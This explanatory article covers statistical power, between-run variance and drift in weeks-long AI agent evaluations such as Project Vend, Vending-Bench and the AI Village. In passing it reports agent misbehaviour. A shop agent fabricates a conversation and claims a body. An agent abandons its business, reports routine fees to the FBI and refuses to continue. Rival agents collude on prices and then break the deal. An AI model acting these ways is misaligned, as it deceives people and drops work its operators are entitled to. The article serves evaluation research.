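# Statistical power, cost and reproducibility of weeks-long AI agent evaluations

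## What is a weeks-long agent evaluation, and what counts as one run?

In a weeks-long agent evaluation, a language model works for days or weeks at an open-ended job, such as running a shop or carrying out a research project, while researchers record what it does. The model works as an agent, acting repeatedly through tools (a web search, an email account, a command line) and seeing the result of each action before it takes the next. Such studies supplement benchmarks, which are large sets of short tasks that a program can usually grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of this type and found that each typically has a sample size of one. Researchers can rerun a benchmark overnight to see whether a result holds, but they usually cannot repeat a study that took a month.

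### Project Vend

In an early study of this type in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers on Slack, the office chat platform. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler.

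A model's scaffold is the software around it, which consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools and the loop that calls the model again after each action. Claudius's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its tools included web search, an email function that could not send real emails, and a place to keep notes. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a month of shop business exceeds that limit, so in the fourth week the agent had little information about the first beyond its notes. Anthropic thinks that better prompts and business tools would have prevented many of the agent's mistakes, which means that the month tested the model and this scaffold together.

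A run is one execution of an evaluation from its starting state to its end. A condition is one of the set-ups that a study compares, such as a particular combination of model, scaffold and environment. The first phase of Project Vend had one condition and one run. Andon Labs later gave Claudius better tools, so the next phase was a new condition rather than a second run of the old one.

A shorter test would have missed some of what Claudius did during the month. An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If the test had ended at the announcement, it would have seemed that Claudius had learned from the mistake. At the end of March, Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs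 employee, and the next morning it wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later returned to normal work. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or how Claudius recovered, and it declined to predict from "this one example" how future agents would behave.

### What the extra length is for

Researchers run these studies for weeks mainly to observe three processes that take time. One is drift, a gradual change in behaviour while the instructions stay the same. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that small biases in how a model uses tools or takes risks can reinforce themselves, because the agent keeps reading its own earlier notes and other agents keep reacting to it.

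Errors can also compound. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending business in which each task is very simple, but some runs still went off course after a single false belief. For instance, an agent that wrongly believed a delivery had arrived sent someone to stock goods that were not there, then misread the failure.

The third process is the growth of lasting relationships. Claudius's customers had weeks to learn that its prices were negotiable, and many took advantage of this. Customers in an hour-long test have no history with the agent and no reason to form a relationship with it.

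### Simulated time, clock time and the field

Weeks-long evaluations come in three kinds, and the differences between them decide how often a team can repeat one.

In the first kind, a long stretch of simulated time passes quickly. Each run of Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Backlund and Petersson's benchmark, covers a simulated year. Its headline score averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In the original version, each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. Most runs took five to ten real hours. Because software controls the clock, a team can start as many copies as it can pay for on the same afternoon, all from the same state. The number of such benchmarks has grown fast. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a vending benchmark, lists others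 that simulate an online store, a cross-border shop, a supermarket and a group of stores with a common warehouse.

In the second kind, the simulation runs for days. Emergence World is a simulated town in which ten agents live, vote and trade for 15 days. Akkil and colleagues call these real-time days in one passage and simulated days in another, though the town's clock follows New York time. If the days are real, each repetition takes another 15 days. Running copies in parallel saves time, and the study ran its five towns that way. But the town uses live weather, news and web pages, so a copy started a month later would receive different data unless the researchers turned those feeds off, which the platform allows.

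In the third kind, field deployments, the agent deals with real people, money or websites. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a group of agents that has pursued a series of goals on the open internet every weekday since April 2025. Andon Labs has moved from office fridges to a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, with human baristas and no clear end date. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents now hire staff and manage supply chains in such businesses with no human making the decisions.

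Spending more money does little to speed up a field deployment. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish an iPhone app. The agent built and submitted a simple breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, but Apple took ten days to decide. Any repeat would have to go through Apple's review queue again, and the team stopped its two rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening the reviewers. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) calls the general difficulty of repeating field deployments the "N = 1 problem". Andon Labs lets agents run radio stations, and when one agent misbehaves on air, the company cannot open hundreds of equivalent stations to measure how often that would happen.

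In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, just short of a week, to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the result.

| Study | Described by | Length | Agents | Runs per condition, as reported | Live environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Epoch AI | One simulated year | 1 | 5 | No |
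| Emergence World | Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | 10 per town | "Several times", number not stated; results shown for one run each | Partly: simulated town with live weather, news and web |
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic | About a month | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| AI Village | Binksmith | Since 1 April 2025, now four hours each weekday | 4 at first, later more than 15 | 1, without a planned end | Yes |
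| Andon Café | Petersson | Since mid-April 2026 | 1 manager at a time | 1 per model, one after the other | Yes |
| App Store trial | Kapoor and colleagues | Ten days | 1 | 1, after two partial rehearsals | Yes |
| Research trials | Kirgis and colleagues | Six days | 1, with helper agents | 1 main run per research question | Yes: open web |

Vending-Bench 2 nominally lasts longer than every other study in the table except the AI Village, yet it is the easiest to repeat. Emergence World is the hardest to assess. Akkil and colleagues write that the broad behaviour of each town stayed the same across repeated runs while the numbers varied. Ten agreeing runs would justify much more confidence than two, but they don't report the number of runs or the individual results, so nobody outside the team can judge how strong that consistency is.

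### Ten agents in one world are one run

Counting runs depends on the unit of replication, which is the thing a study must repeat to learn how much its outcome varies. When ten agents share a town, the unit is the town, because the agents vote on the same rules, pass credits to one another and can burn down buildings that all of them use. If all ten die, the study has observed one collapse rather than ten independent deaths, since the first few deaths may well have caused the rest. Researchers would need to run more towns to learn how often such a town collapses.

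Agents that compete affect each other's results just as much. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version of Vending-Bench in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on one street and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Each agent's earnings depended on the prices the other two charged, so the three final balances from one such market count as one run.

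The same reasoning applies to successive weeks of one deployment. The AI Village usually gets a new goal every Monday, but a year of it doesn't count as some fifty separate experiments, because the agents keep their memories from one goal to the next and each week starts from whatever the last one left behind. The problem is more acute at the café. When Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as manager, the new agent took over an existing business, so the two models had different starting states. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which reports on eight months of software development by one person with one agent, correctly gives its sample size as one and notes that the models, the tools and the person's own skill all changed along the way.

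Separate deployments come closer to being separate runs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users. Seven machines in different places, with different customers, would count as seven runs if they all had the same set-up. But the report also lists six language models. If each model had kept its own machine, at most one model could have had two machines, and a difference in sales between two models might be due to their different customers.

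Sometimes the count depends on what the researchers want to know. Kirgis and colleagues report five runs: two pilots, two main runs and a check with another model and scaffold. The two main runs used the same model and scaffold but had different research questions. They count as two observations of whether the agent can do open-ended AI research in general. They cannot be pooled to measure how reliably it handles one particular question, because each question had only one main run.

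### Variance, intervals and power

Between-run variance is how much an outcome differs across independent runs of the same condition. Backlund and Petersson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet run a vending machine five times, starting with $500 each time. Its average final net worth was about $2,218, but the worst run ended at $476. A reader who saw only that run would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

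A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95 percent, would contain the true value. For example, Google runs each model five times on the 100 short programming tasks in its *Android Bench* benchmark. The top model solves 84.5 percent of them, with an interval from 79.9 to 88.8, and the runner-up solves 80.2 percent, with an interval from 73.5 to 86.6. The two intervals overlap over most of their length, so even after 500 attempts by each model, their order is less certain than the ranking suggests. A month in one shop yields a single final balance. An interval for that balance would have to reflect how much balances vary between runs, which researchers cannot estimate from one run, however carefully they record it.

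Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power rises with the number of runs and the size of the effect, and falls as variance between runs grows. Suppose one model bankrupts its shop in one run out of ten and another in three out of ten, a large difference to a shop owner. If studies ran each model five times, the second model would fail more often than the first in only about two-thirds of them. In the rest, the two models would tie or the second would fail less often. This calculation is generous because it counts even one extra failure as a detection.

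## Why do two runs of the same evaluation end differently?

Two runs of the same condition can differ because the model writes different text, a tool or server behaves differently, or the outside world has changed. Random variation in the model's text averages out over many runs. But if two models are tested in different months, changes in the world between those months can make the better model look worse, even over many runs.

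### Chance inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always picks that token.

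Even at temperature 0, where a model should in principle always give the same answer to the same prompt, its answers often differ because the scores vary slightly. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

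A model's token scores come from enormous numbers of such sums. Companies that serve a model to many users process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chips add the numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one scores higher.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, list batching, rounding and hardware differences among the causes, citing earlier work by Yuan and colleagues and by He and Thinking Machines Lab. They also measured how much an evaluation's result varies between runs. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which an agent edits the code and automated tests check the repair. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and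 each model's usual setting). Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Most published scores on such benchmarks come from a single run. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0 with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 19.8 percent of the problems in its worst run and 25.2 percent in its best. Many readers would take a 5.4-point difference between two versions of a model for progress.

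Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any combination. With the simpler scaffold, nano-agent, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so that rise may be chance, but the spread did not fall in any of the six comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance. Temperature 0 also reduced the share of problems that the model DeepSWE-preview solved on nano-agent, from 31.4 percent at temperature 1.0 to 20.4 percent. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would not get it, and would test a much weaker agent than the one people use.

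### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same problem and found the first token where they differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their length. Because a model computes each new token from all the text so far, the probabilities then differ at every later step too.

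In one pair of runs at temperature 0, for example, Qwen3-32B had to change the part of Django, a framework for building websites, that splits long lists into pages. The outputs matched for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the relevant code in one run, and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the problem.

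The evidence does not show that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. Early divergence is normal even between runs that end with the same result, and both Django runs made many more choices after that point. To find the choice that mattered, a researcher would have to restart the runs from several points and see how often the continuations from each point succeeded.

A score averaged over 500 problems hides most of this variation. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of the problems in an average run. Over five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time, so it solved more than a third of the problems in some attempts but not others. The overall score moved by only a few points because lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel across the whole benchmark. A weeks-long evaluation is more like a single problem than the whole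 benchmark, so good or bad luck in one run does not average out.

This limits how well the paper's advice on sample size applies to weeks-long evaluations. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study needs 9 runs of each agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs, and a 5-point difference takes 2. But each of those runs contains 500 attempts, while a run of a month-long shop evaluation is a single attempt. The spread between such runs can be a large fraction of the average result.

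The paper argues that variance should grow as tasks get longer, since small differences have more time to build up. It does not test this on long tasks, and both of its scaffolds kept the full conversation in the model's context, whereas most agents that work for weeks need to condense their history repeatedly. In the AI Village, according to Binksmith, the software prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what to keep, and the agent then starts a new session from its notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them.

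Two runs can diverge each time an agent rewrites its memory, and whatever the agent leaves out may be lost for good. Binksmith mentions agents that left out the fact that they had a Twitter account and never tweeted again. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1, in the same project, noticed that the agents were talking in circles on social media sites built for AI agents and noted some threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it turned the note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", with a long list of forbidden threads. A second run of the same week might have kept the original note or lost it.

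### Some tasks vary more than others

Runs that start differently can still end with similar results if many routes lead to the same outcome. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Each run lasted 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. On six of the benchmarks, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 four runs instead of one.

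| Benchmark | What the machine-learning model does | Improvement over the published model in each run (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifies short-lived or changing objects in the sky | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 |
| DART-Eval | Predicts activity in the genome from DNA sequences | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 |
| TIDMAD | Removes noise from data in a search for dark matter | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 |
| CheMixHub | Predicts properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 |
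| Mars-Bench | Finds features in images of Mars | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 |
| PFDelta | Estimates power flows in an electricity grid | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 |

The runs agree closely on the first five benchmarks, where the gains came from standard engineering. On Mars-Bench, for instance, most of the gain came from starting with a stronger model, which the agent did in every run. PFDelta scores a model by how badly its answers violate the physics of the grid, and the largest gains there depended on putting that same error into the training objective. This idea was less obvious, and the agent had it in only two of the four runs. Those two runs improved the model about twice as much as the other two. The average improvement across the four was 47.9 percent, but every run differed from that average by more than 15 percentage points.

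Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from engineering recur from run to run, while gains from insight vary more. This is plausible, but only one of the six benchmarks depended on an insight, so the contrast depends on four runs of PFDelta. Weeks-long evaluations probably resemble PFDelta more often than Mars-Bench, because finding one good supplier or forming one false belief can shape the rest of the run.

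In Vending-Bench, a mistake often decided how a run ended. The agent in this simulation runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers through web search, orders by email and instructs a second agent to stock the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, but Backlund and Petersson report that it grew in only three of them. The other two runs ended at or below the starting $500, so those three must have averaged more than $3,300. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run out of five. In the other four it failed within days and sold nothing.

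Most of the collapses began when the agent wrongly believed a delivery had arrived. It tried to stock the goods on the morning of the expected date, but they came later in the day. An agent that waited or checked again lost almost nothing. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime and refused to continue. The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini started from the same error. That agent later began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

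Recovery also depended partly on chance. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old email, inferred from the date that the goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones seem to avoid total collapse in this kind of task. In *AutoVend*, where an agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days, all 15 runs by five recent models ended with more than the starting capital. Results still varied between runs of the same model. The standard deviation over three runs was 45.6 percent of the mean for Kimi K3 and around 11 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although these three had very different average earnings.

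*AutoVend* also helps to distinguish variation caused by the agent from variation caused by the simulated world. All the agents' runs used the same frozen world and the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. For comparison, the team ran a set of fixed stocking rules, which make no random choices, with three different seeds. The results varied by only 1.1 percent. Chance events in the market therefore had little effect on a fixed strategy, and most of the variation between the agents' runs must have started with their own decisions. The individual percentages are less reliable, because a standard deviation from three runs could easily be half or double the true value.

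### Tools, servers and hardware

Tools also add variation. A page may take too long to load, a service may refuse requests above a certain rate, or a provider may be down for an hour. The error message becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so it can change the course of a run just as a chance token can. Even successful calls to a live website rarely return exactly the same text twice. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially shifted models' scores, even though the meaning stayed the same.

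Some evaluations include problems on purpose. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 has late and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Every model faces these problems, and handling them is part of the task. An accidental outage, however, affects one run and not another, and a researcher who doesn't check the logs for it may attribute the result to the model.

How much an accident matters depends partly on how the study limits its runs. Zhong and colleagues gave each agent 12 hours of clock time. Their agents often left processors idle or started jobs that competed for the same hardware, and on a slower machine any agent would have finished fewer experiments before the deadline. The AI Village also runs by the clock, so a slow connection to one company's model would leave that agent with time for fewer actions. Vending-Bench limits messages instead, so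 a slow server only makes the researchers wait. However, the message limit also meant that agents that used their messages sparingly got through more simulated days, and o3-mini reached day 222.

Results may also depend on which company serves the model. Providers of the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) may use different numerical precision, limits on text length or software for reading tool calls. AIgazine, a news site, reports that Andon Labs tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, on Vending-Bench through two providers. The model earned more when served by its developer, Moonshot AI, than by a third party, and the higher result made it the best open model on the benchmark.

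This is weak evidence for a provider effect. It is a second-hand account of two lines on a chart, and Vending-Bench results vary so much that two sets of five runs through the same provider could also produce visibly different lines. A convincing test would send runs through both providers in the same week and report every final balance. But a provider effect is plausible enough that a study should name the provider as part of the condition and not switch providers halfway.

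Teams also have to decide what to do with a run that breaks. Zhong and colleagues repeated any run in which the agent failed to save a finished model for scoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved one at the first attempt on 13 of the 20 benchmarks. Four benchmarks took two attempts, two took three and one took five. They warn that this probably inflates Gemini's average, because the scores include no penalty for reruns. It is fair to repeat a run that a power cut ended, but if the agent forgets to save its work, that failure is a result, and a repeat discards it. In long runs it can be hard to tell whether an outside fault or the agent caused the failure, so a team should settle its rule for repeats before it sees any scores.

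### When the world changes between runs

Environment drift is change over time in the websites, tools, people or scaffold that an agent interacts with. The AI Village encountered it when its operators repeated a charity fundraiser. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025, but much more capable models raised $510 in a similar number of hours in 2026.

Tekofsky, writing for the operators, thinks the main reason was a loss of public interest. Most donations in 2025 came from people following the agents' progress. At that time, viewers could write in the agents' group chat, where they encouraged and helped the agents. By 2026 the operators had closed the chat to humans. People had also grown used to AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less novel.

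Other things had changed too. The agents had spent the previous week on websites for AI agents, and they then aimed most of their publicity at other agents, which are unlikely to donate. On one blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus posted all but 190 of the 187,460 comments. The operators also added a new model, Kimi K2.6, in the last days of the campaign.

Tekofsky rejects the idea that the older models were better at fundraising, and points out that the newer ones made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. The smaller audience is a good explanation for much of the fall. But choosing to advertise to other agents was also poor fundraising, and two totals are not enough to tell how much each reduced donations. The operators cannot rerun the comparison either, because another fundraiser by AI agents would not have the novelty of the first.

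Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar problem. Petersson says it lost 6,000 (he does not name the currency) over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro. After about a month under GPT-5.5, it seemed to be doing better. But Gemini was in charge when newspapers were writing about the opening, and GPT-5.5 took over after that attention had faded. The publicity could have helped or hurt Gemini, because it brings in paying customers but may also bring in people who come to trick the manager. Gemini did give one customer a 99 percent discount. Petersson says the environment is too messy for a clean comparison.

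Simulations can also change over time if they depend on outside services. In the original Vending-Bench, a search engine looked up real suppliers and GPT-4o wrote their replies to the agent's emails. If the search results or the version of GPT-4o changed, a model tested a year later would deal with different suppliers, even though the benchmark's code hadn't changed. *AutoVend* avoids this because it uses a fixed set of sales records and formulas.

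### Changes of scaffold and human help

In a long study, the researchers' own changes cause some of the drift in results. Binksmith writes that the AI Village team constantly tries to improve its scaffold. The team has also given Gemini agents extra reminders about mistakes they kept making, such as clicking on something before looking up its position on the screen. These changes are sensible in a project meant to show what agents can do, but they also mean that an agent's improvement over a year is partly due to the team's work.

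The effect of a scaffold can be large. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the problems on nano-agent and 34.9 percent on R2E-Gym, a gap almost five times the largest spread between identical runs. The two scaffolds differed in several ways, including the limit on tool calls, which was 500 on nano-agent and 100 on R2E-Gym. A team that raised such a limit halfway through a study could easily mistake the result for an improvement in the model.

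Human help during a run is a subtler source of variation. The AI Village's operators usually send one message to set the week's goal and one to four more to steer the agents. They may pause the project to fix a fault, explain a confusing feature or redirect agents that have misread a goal. At other times they let the agents wander to see what happens. The agents must also ask permission before contacting people who have not written to them first, and the operators approve only messages they expect to be of real value to the recipient.

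Operators mostly step in when something has gone wrong, so the worst runs get the most help. This help raises their results and makes the runs look more alike than they otherwise would. Viewers had a less predictable influence between April and August 2025, when anyone could write in the chat. They rescued stuck agents, but they also sent agents on unrelated errands and sometimes trolled them.

Vending-Bench limits outside intervention more strictly than field deployments can. Its only prompt from outside the simulated business is an automatic, identically worded reminder to keep using the tools. In field deployments, operators have to be able to stop an agent that is about to cause harm. They can still write down in advance when they will step in, and record each intervention so that readers can see which results involved human help.

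### Why more runs do not cure drift

Suppose that the result of a run is the sum of three parts: the model's true average m, the effect of the period d, and chance. If model A runs in the spring and model B in the autumn, the difference between their average results estimates

(m_B − m_A) + (d_autumn − d_spring).

More runs in each season shrink the chance part but don't change the second bracket. If Andon Labs had opened 100 cafés under Gemini and handed them all to GPT after the publicity had died down, it would have a very precise measurement of the combined effect of the new manager and the end of the publicity. The confidence interval would be narrow, and it could easily exclude the true difference between the models.

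Running both conditions in the same period solves this, since d is then the same for both and drops out of the difference. For software, the main obstacle is cost. A team testing a new model can rerun the old one alongside it instead of relying on last year's score, if the developer still offers the old model. When Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7, for example, Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. It became less suspicious after reading that Anthropic had removed some training in business skills from the newer model. That may well explain the lower score, but rerunning both models side by side would have tested directly whether the benchmark had changed.

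If only one condition can run at a time, the researchers can randomise the order. A café could divide its year into pairs of weeks and toss a coin for each pair to decide which model goes first. Drift would still affect individual weeks, but it would not systematically favour one model, and with enough pairs its effects would tend to cancel. One switch from Gemini to GPT cannot achieve this, because even if a coin had chosen the order, one model would have had all the early months and the other all the later ones.

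Frequent switching creates another problem, because each manager inherits the stock, prices and promises of the last. Resetting the stock and prices between periods would help, but customers would still remember the earlier periods. Running each model in its own café would avoid this, but then a difference in profit might be due to the neighbourhood. A fair test would need several cafés, randomly assigned to the models. Fundraisers are even harder to run side by side, because two held in the same week would compete for the same donors.

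The AI Village has tried one such comparison, to check whether its scaffold was holding the agents back. The team added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two copies worked in the same village for four months, and the operators noticed no major difference in competence. Both copies faced the same goals, websites and news, so drift is unlikely to have created a difference or hidden one. But there was only one copy in each scaffold, the two could influence each other, and the operators judged them by overall impression. A very large scaffold effect is therefore unlikely in that setting, but the operators could have missed a moderate one.

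## What can be concluded from one run, or from five?

One run can show that an agent can do something, or that it can fail in a certain way. Estimating how often it does so, or which of two models does it more often, takes many more runs than weeks-long studies usually have. The calculations also assume that runs are independent and conditions stay the same, so any drift in conditions would weaken the conclusions further.

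### "This can happen"

An agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple. That one run is enough to show that an agent can do this, even if a hundred later runs fail. Claudius, an agent running a shop, promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer, which showed that such an agent can lose track of the fact that it has no body. These conclusions apply only to the set-up in which each event occurred, including the scaffold and any human help.

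An event seen in a single run gives very little information about its rate, the share of runs in which it would occur. An event with a rate of 2 percent would appear in only one run in fifty, so seeing it in the first run would be surprising. But if a researcher rules out only the rates that would produce the event less than 5 percent of the time, every rate from 5 to 100 percent remains possible.

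Even that lower limit holds only if the researchers chose the behaviour before the run, and nobody at Anthropic had planned to count promises about blazers. An agent can do so many odd things in a month that researchers will probably see one even if each is very rare. They can partly avoid this problem by counting a wider class of events in later runs, such as any claim by the agent to have a body.

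### "This happens often"

In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth grew in three of five runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is 15 to 95 percent, so the result is consistent with both a model that usually fails and one that nearly always succeeds.

If all five runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 55 percent, because an agent with that rate would succeed five times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Five successes therefore support the claim that the agent succeeds in more than half of runs, but not a much stronger claim. For a rate near one half, the margin of error is roughly 1/√n for n runs, which is 20 percentage points with 25 runs and 10 points with 100.

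Averages of a quantity such as profit have the same problem. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the 95 percent interval for the average is

average ± t × s/√n,

where t is a multiplier that grows when n is small, because s is then uncertain too. The interval extends 1.24 standard deviations to each side with five runs, 2.5 with three and 9 with two. For Kimi K3 in *AutoVend*, with its standard deviation of 45.6 percent of the mean over three runs, the interval for the true average runs from below zero to more than twice the observed figure.

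### "This does not happen"

Weeks-long evaluations often look for rare but serious behaviour, such as fraud or the deletion of important files. If the behaviour has rate p, the probability that n independent runs all pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs this gives 45 percent, so an agent that commits fraud in almost half of its runs could still show no fraud in a five-run study.

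The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the upper limit at 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With few runs p is not small, so the rule gives limits that are too high.

| Runs without the behaviour | Highest plausible rate (percent) | Rule of three (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 300 |
| 3 | 63 | 100 |
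| 5 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 26 | 30 |
| 25 | 11 | 12 |
| 59 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 299 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Researchers can use the same formula to plan how many runs a study needs. A behaviour that occurs in 10 percent of runs has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of appearing at least once in five runs. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 29 runs.

Even a low rate of harm matters if many copies of an agent will be in use. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 percent of its months. Five month-long runs would show no harm 95 percent of the time, but a company that ran a thousand such agents would have about ten incidents a month. The researchers would need 299 months without harm, or about 25 years of operation, to bring the upper limit down to 1 percent by observation alone. They could run the months in parallel in a simulation but could hardly do so in real cafés.

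### "A does it more than B"

Comparing two models is harder because chance affects both models' results. Suppose a study runs each model n times, and each model's results have a between-run standard deviation of s. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error (typical chance variation) of s√(2/n). Under the usual 5 percent threshold, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total.

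Let d be the true difference divided by s. The condition is then d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives

n = 2 × 2.80²/d² ≈ 15.7/d² runs of each model.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes s is known, but a real study must estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this adds about one run per model.

| True difference d | Runs of each model for 80 percent power | Power with five runs of each model |
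|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 6 percent |
| 0.5 | 64 | 11 percent |
| 1 | 17 | 29 percent |
| 2 | 6 | 79 percent |

With five runs of each model, a study can therefore reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. The standard deviation differs between models. To detect a 20 percent difference in earnings in *AutoVend*, a study would need 6 runs of each model if both had a standard deviation of 11 percent, like most of the agents there, and 83 if both varied as much as Kimi K3. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate from three runs, the study needs four times as many runs.

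Detecting a difference in rates takes a similar number of runs. A study needs about 62 runs of each model to distinguish a bankruptcy rate of 10 percent from one of 30 percent with 80 percent power.

### How agent-based modelling chooses its number of runs

Agent-based modelling is an older field that simulates populations of simple agents, such as households or drivers, that follow programmed rules rather than using a language model. Its simulations also depend on chance, and its researchers have worked out several rules for how many times to run them.

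One rule is to add runs until the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, stops changing. Suppose it is 0.42 with 10 runs, 0.28 with 500, and 0.21 with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. If the researcher ignores changes smaller than 0.01, 1,000 runs are enough. A simulation with several outcomes needs enough runs for its least stable outcome.

This rule suits programs that are cheap to run thousands of times but is of little use for an agent that runs a shop for a month. It also works badly when the mean is close to zero, as a struggling shop's mean profit may be, because the ratio then becomes very large and unstable.

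The field's other main rule, which applies more directly to agent evaluations, is to decide what size of difference would matter and calculate the number of runs from the power formula. That formula assumes bell-shaped results, but agent evaluations often produce other shapes because some runs collapse while others do well. Agent-based modellers have tested how much this matters by drawing thousands of artificial samples with a difference of half a standard deviation. They used bell-shaped results, two skewed distributions and a simulated population whose size had a flat, two-peaked distribution. Across these cases, the standard test (the t-test) needed between 59 and 65 runs per condition. The formula gives 64, so it works well for samples of about that size. With five runs, the shape of the results can matter much more.

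### Three runs against three

A permutation test does not assume that results follow a distribution of any particular shape. If two models are equivalent, every way of assigning the labels "A" and "B" to their results is equally likely. The test counts how many assignments would produce a difference between the models at least as large as the observed one.

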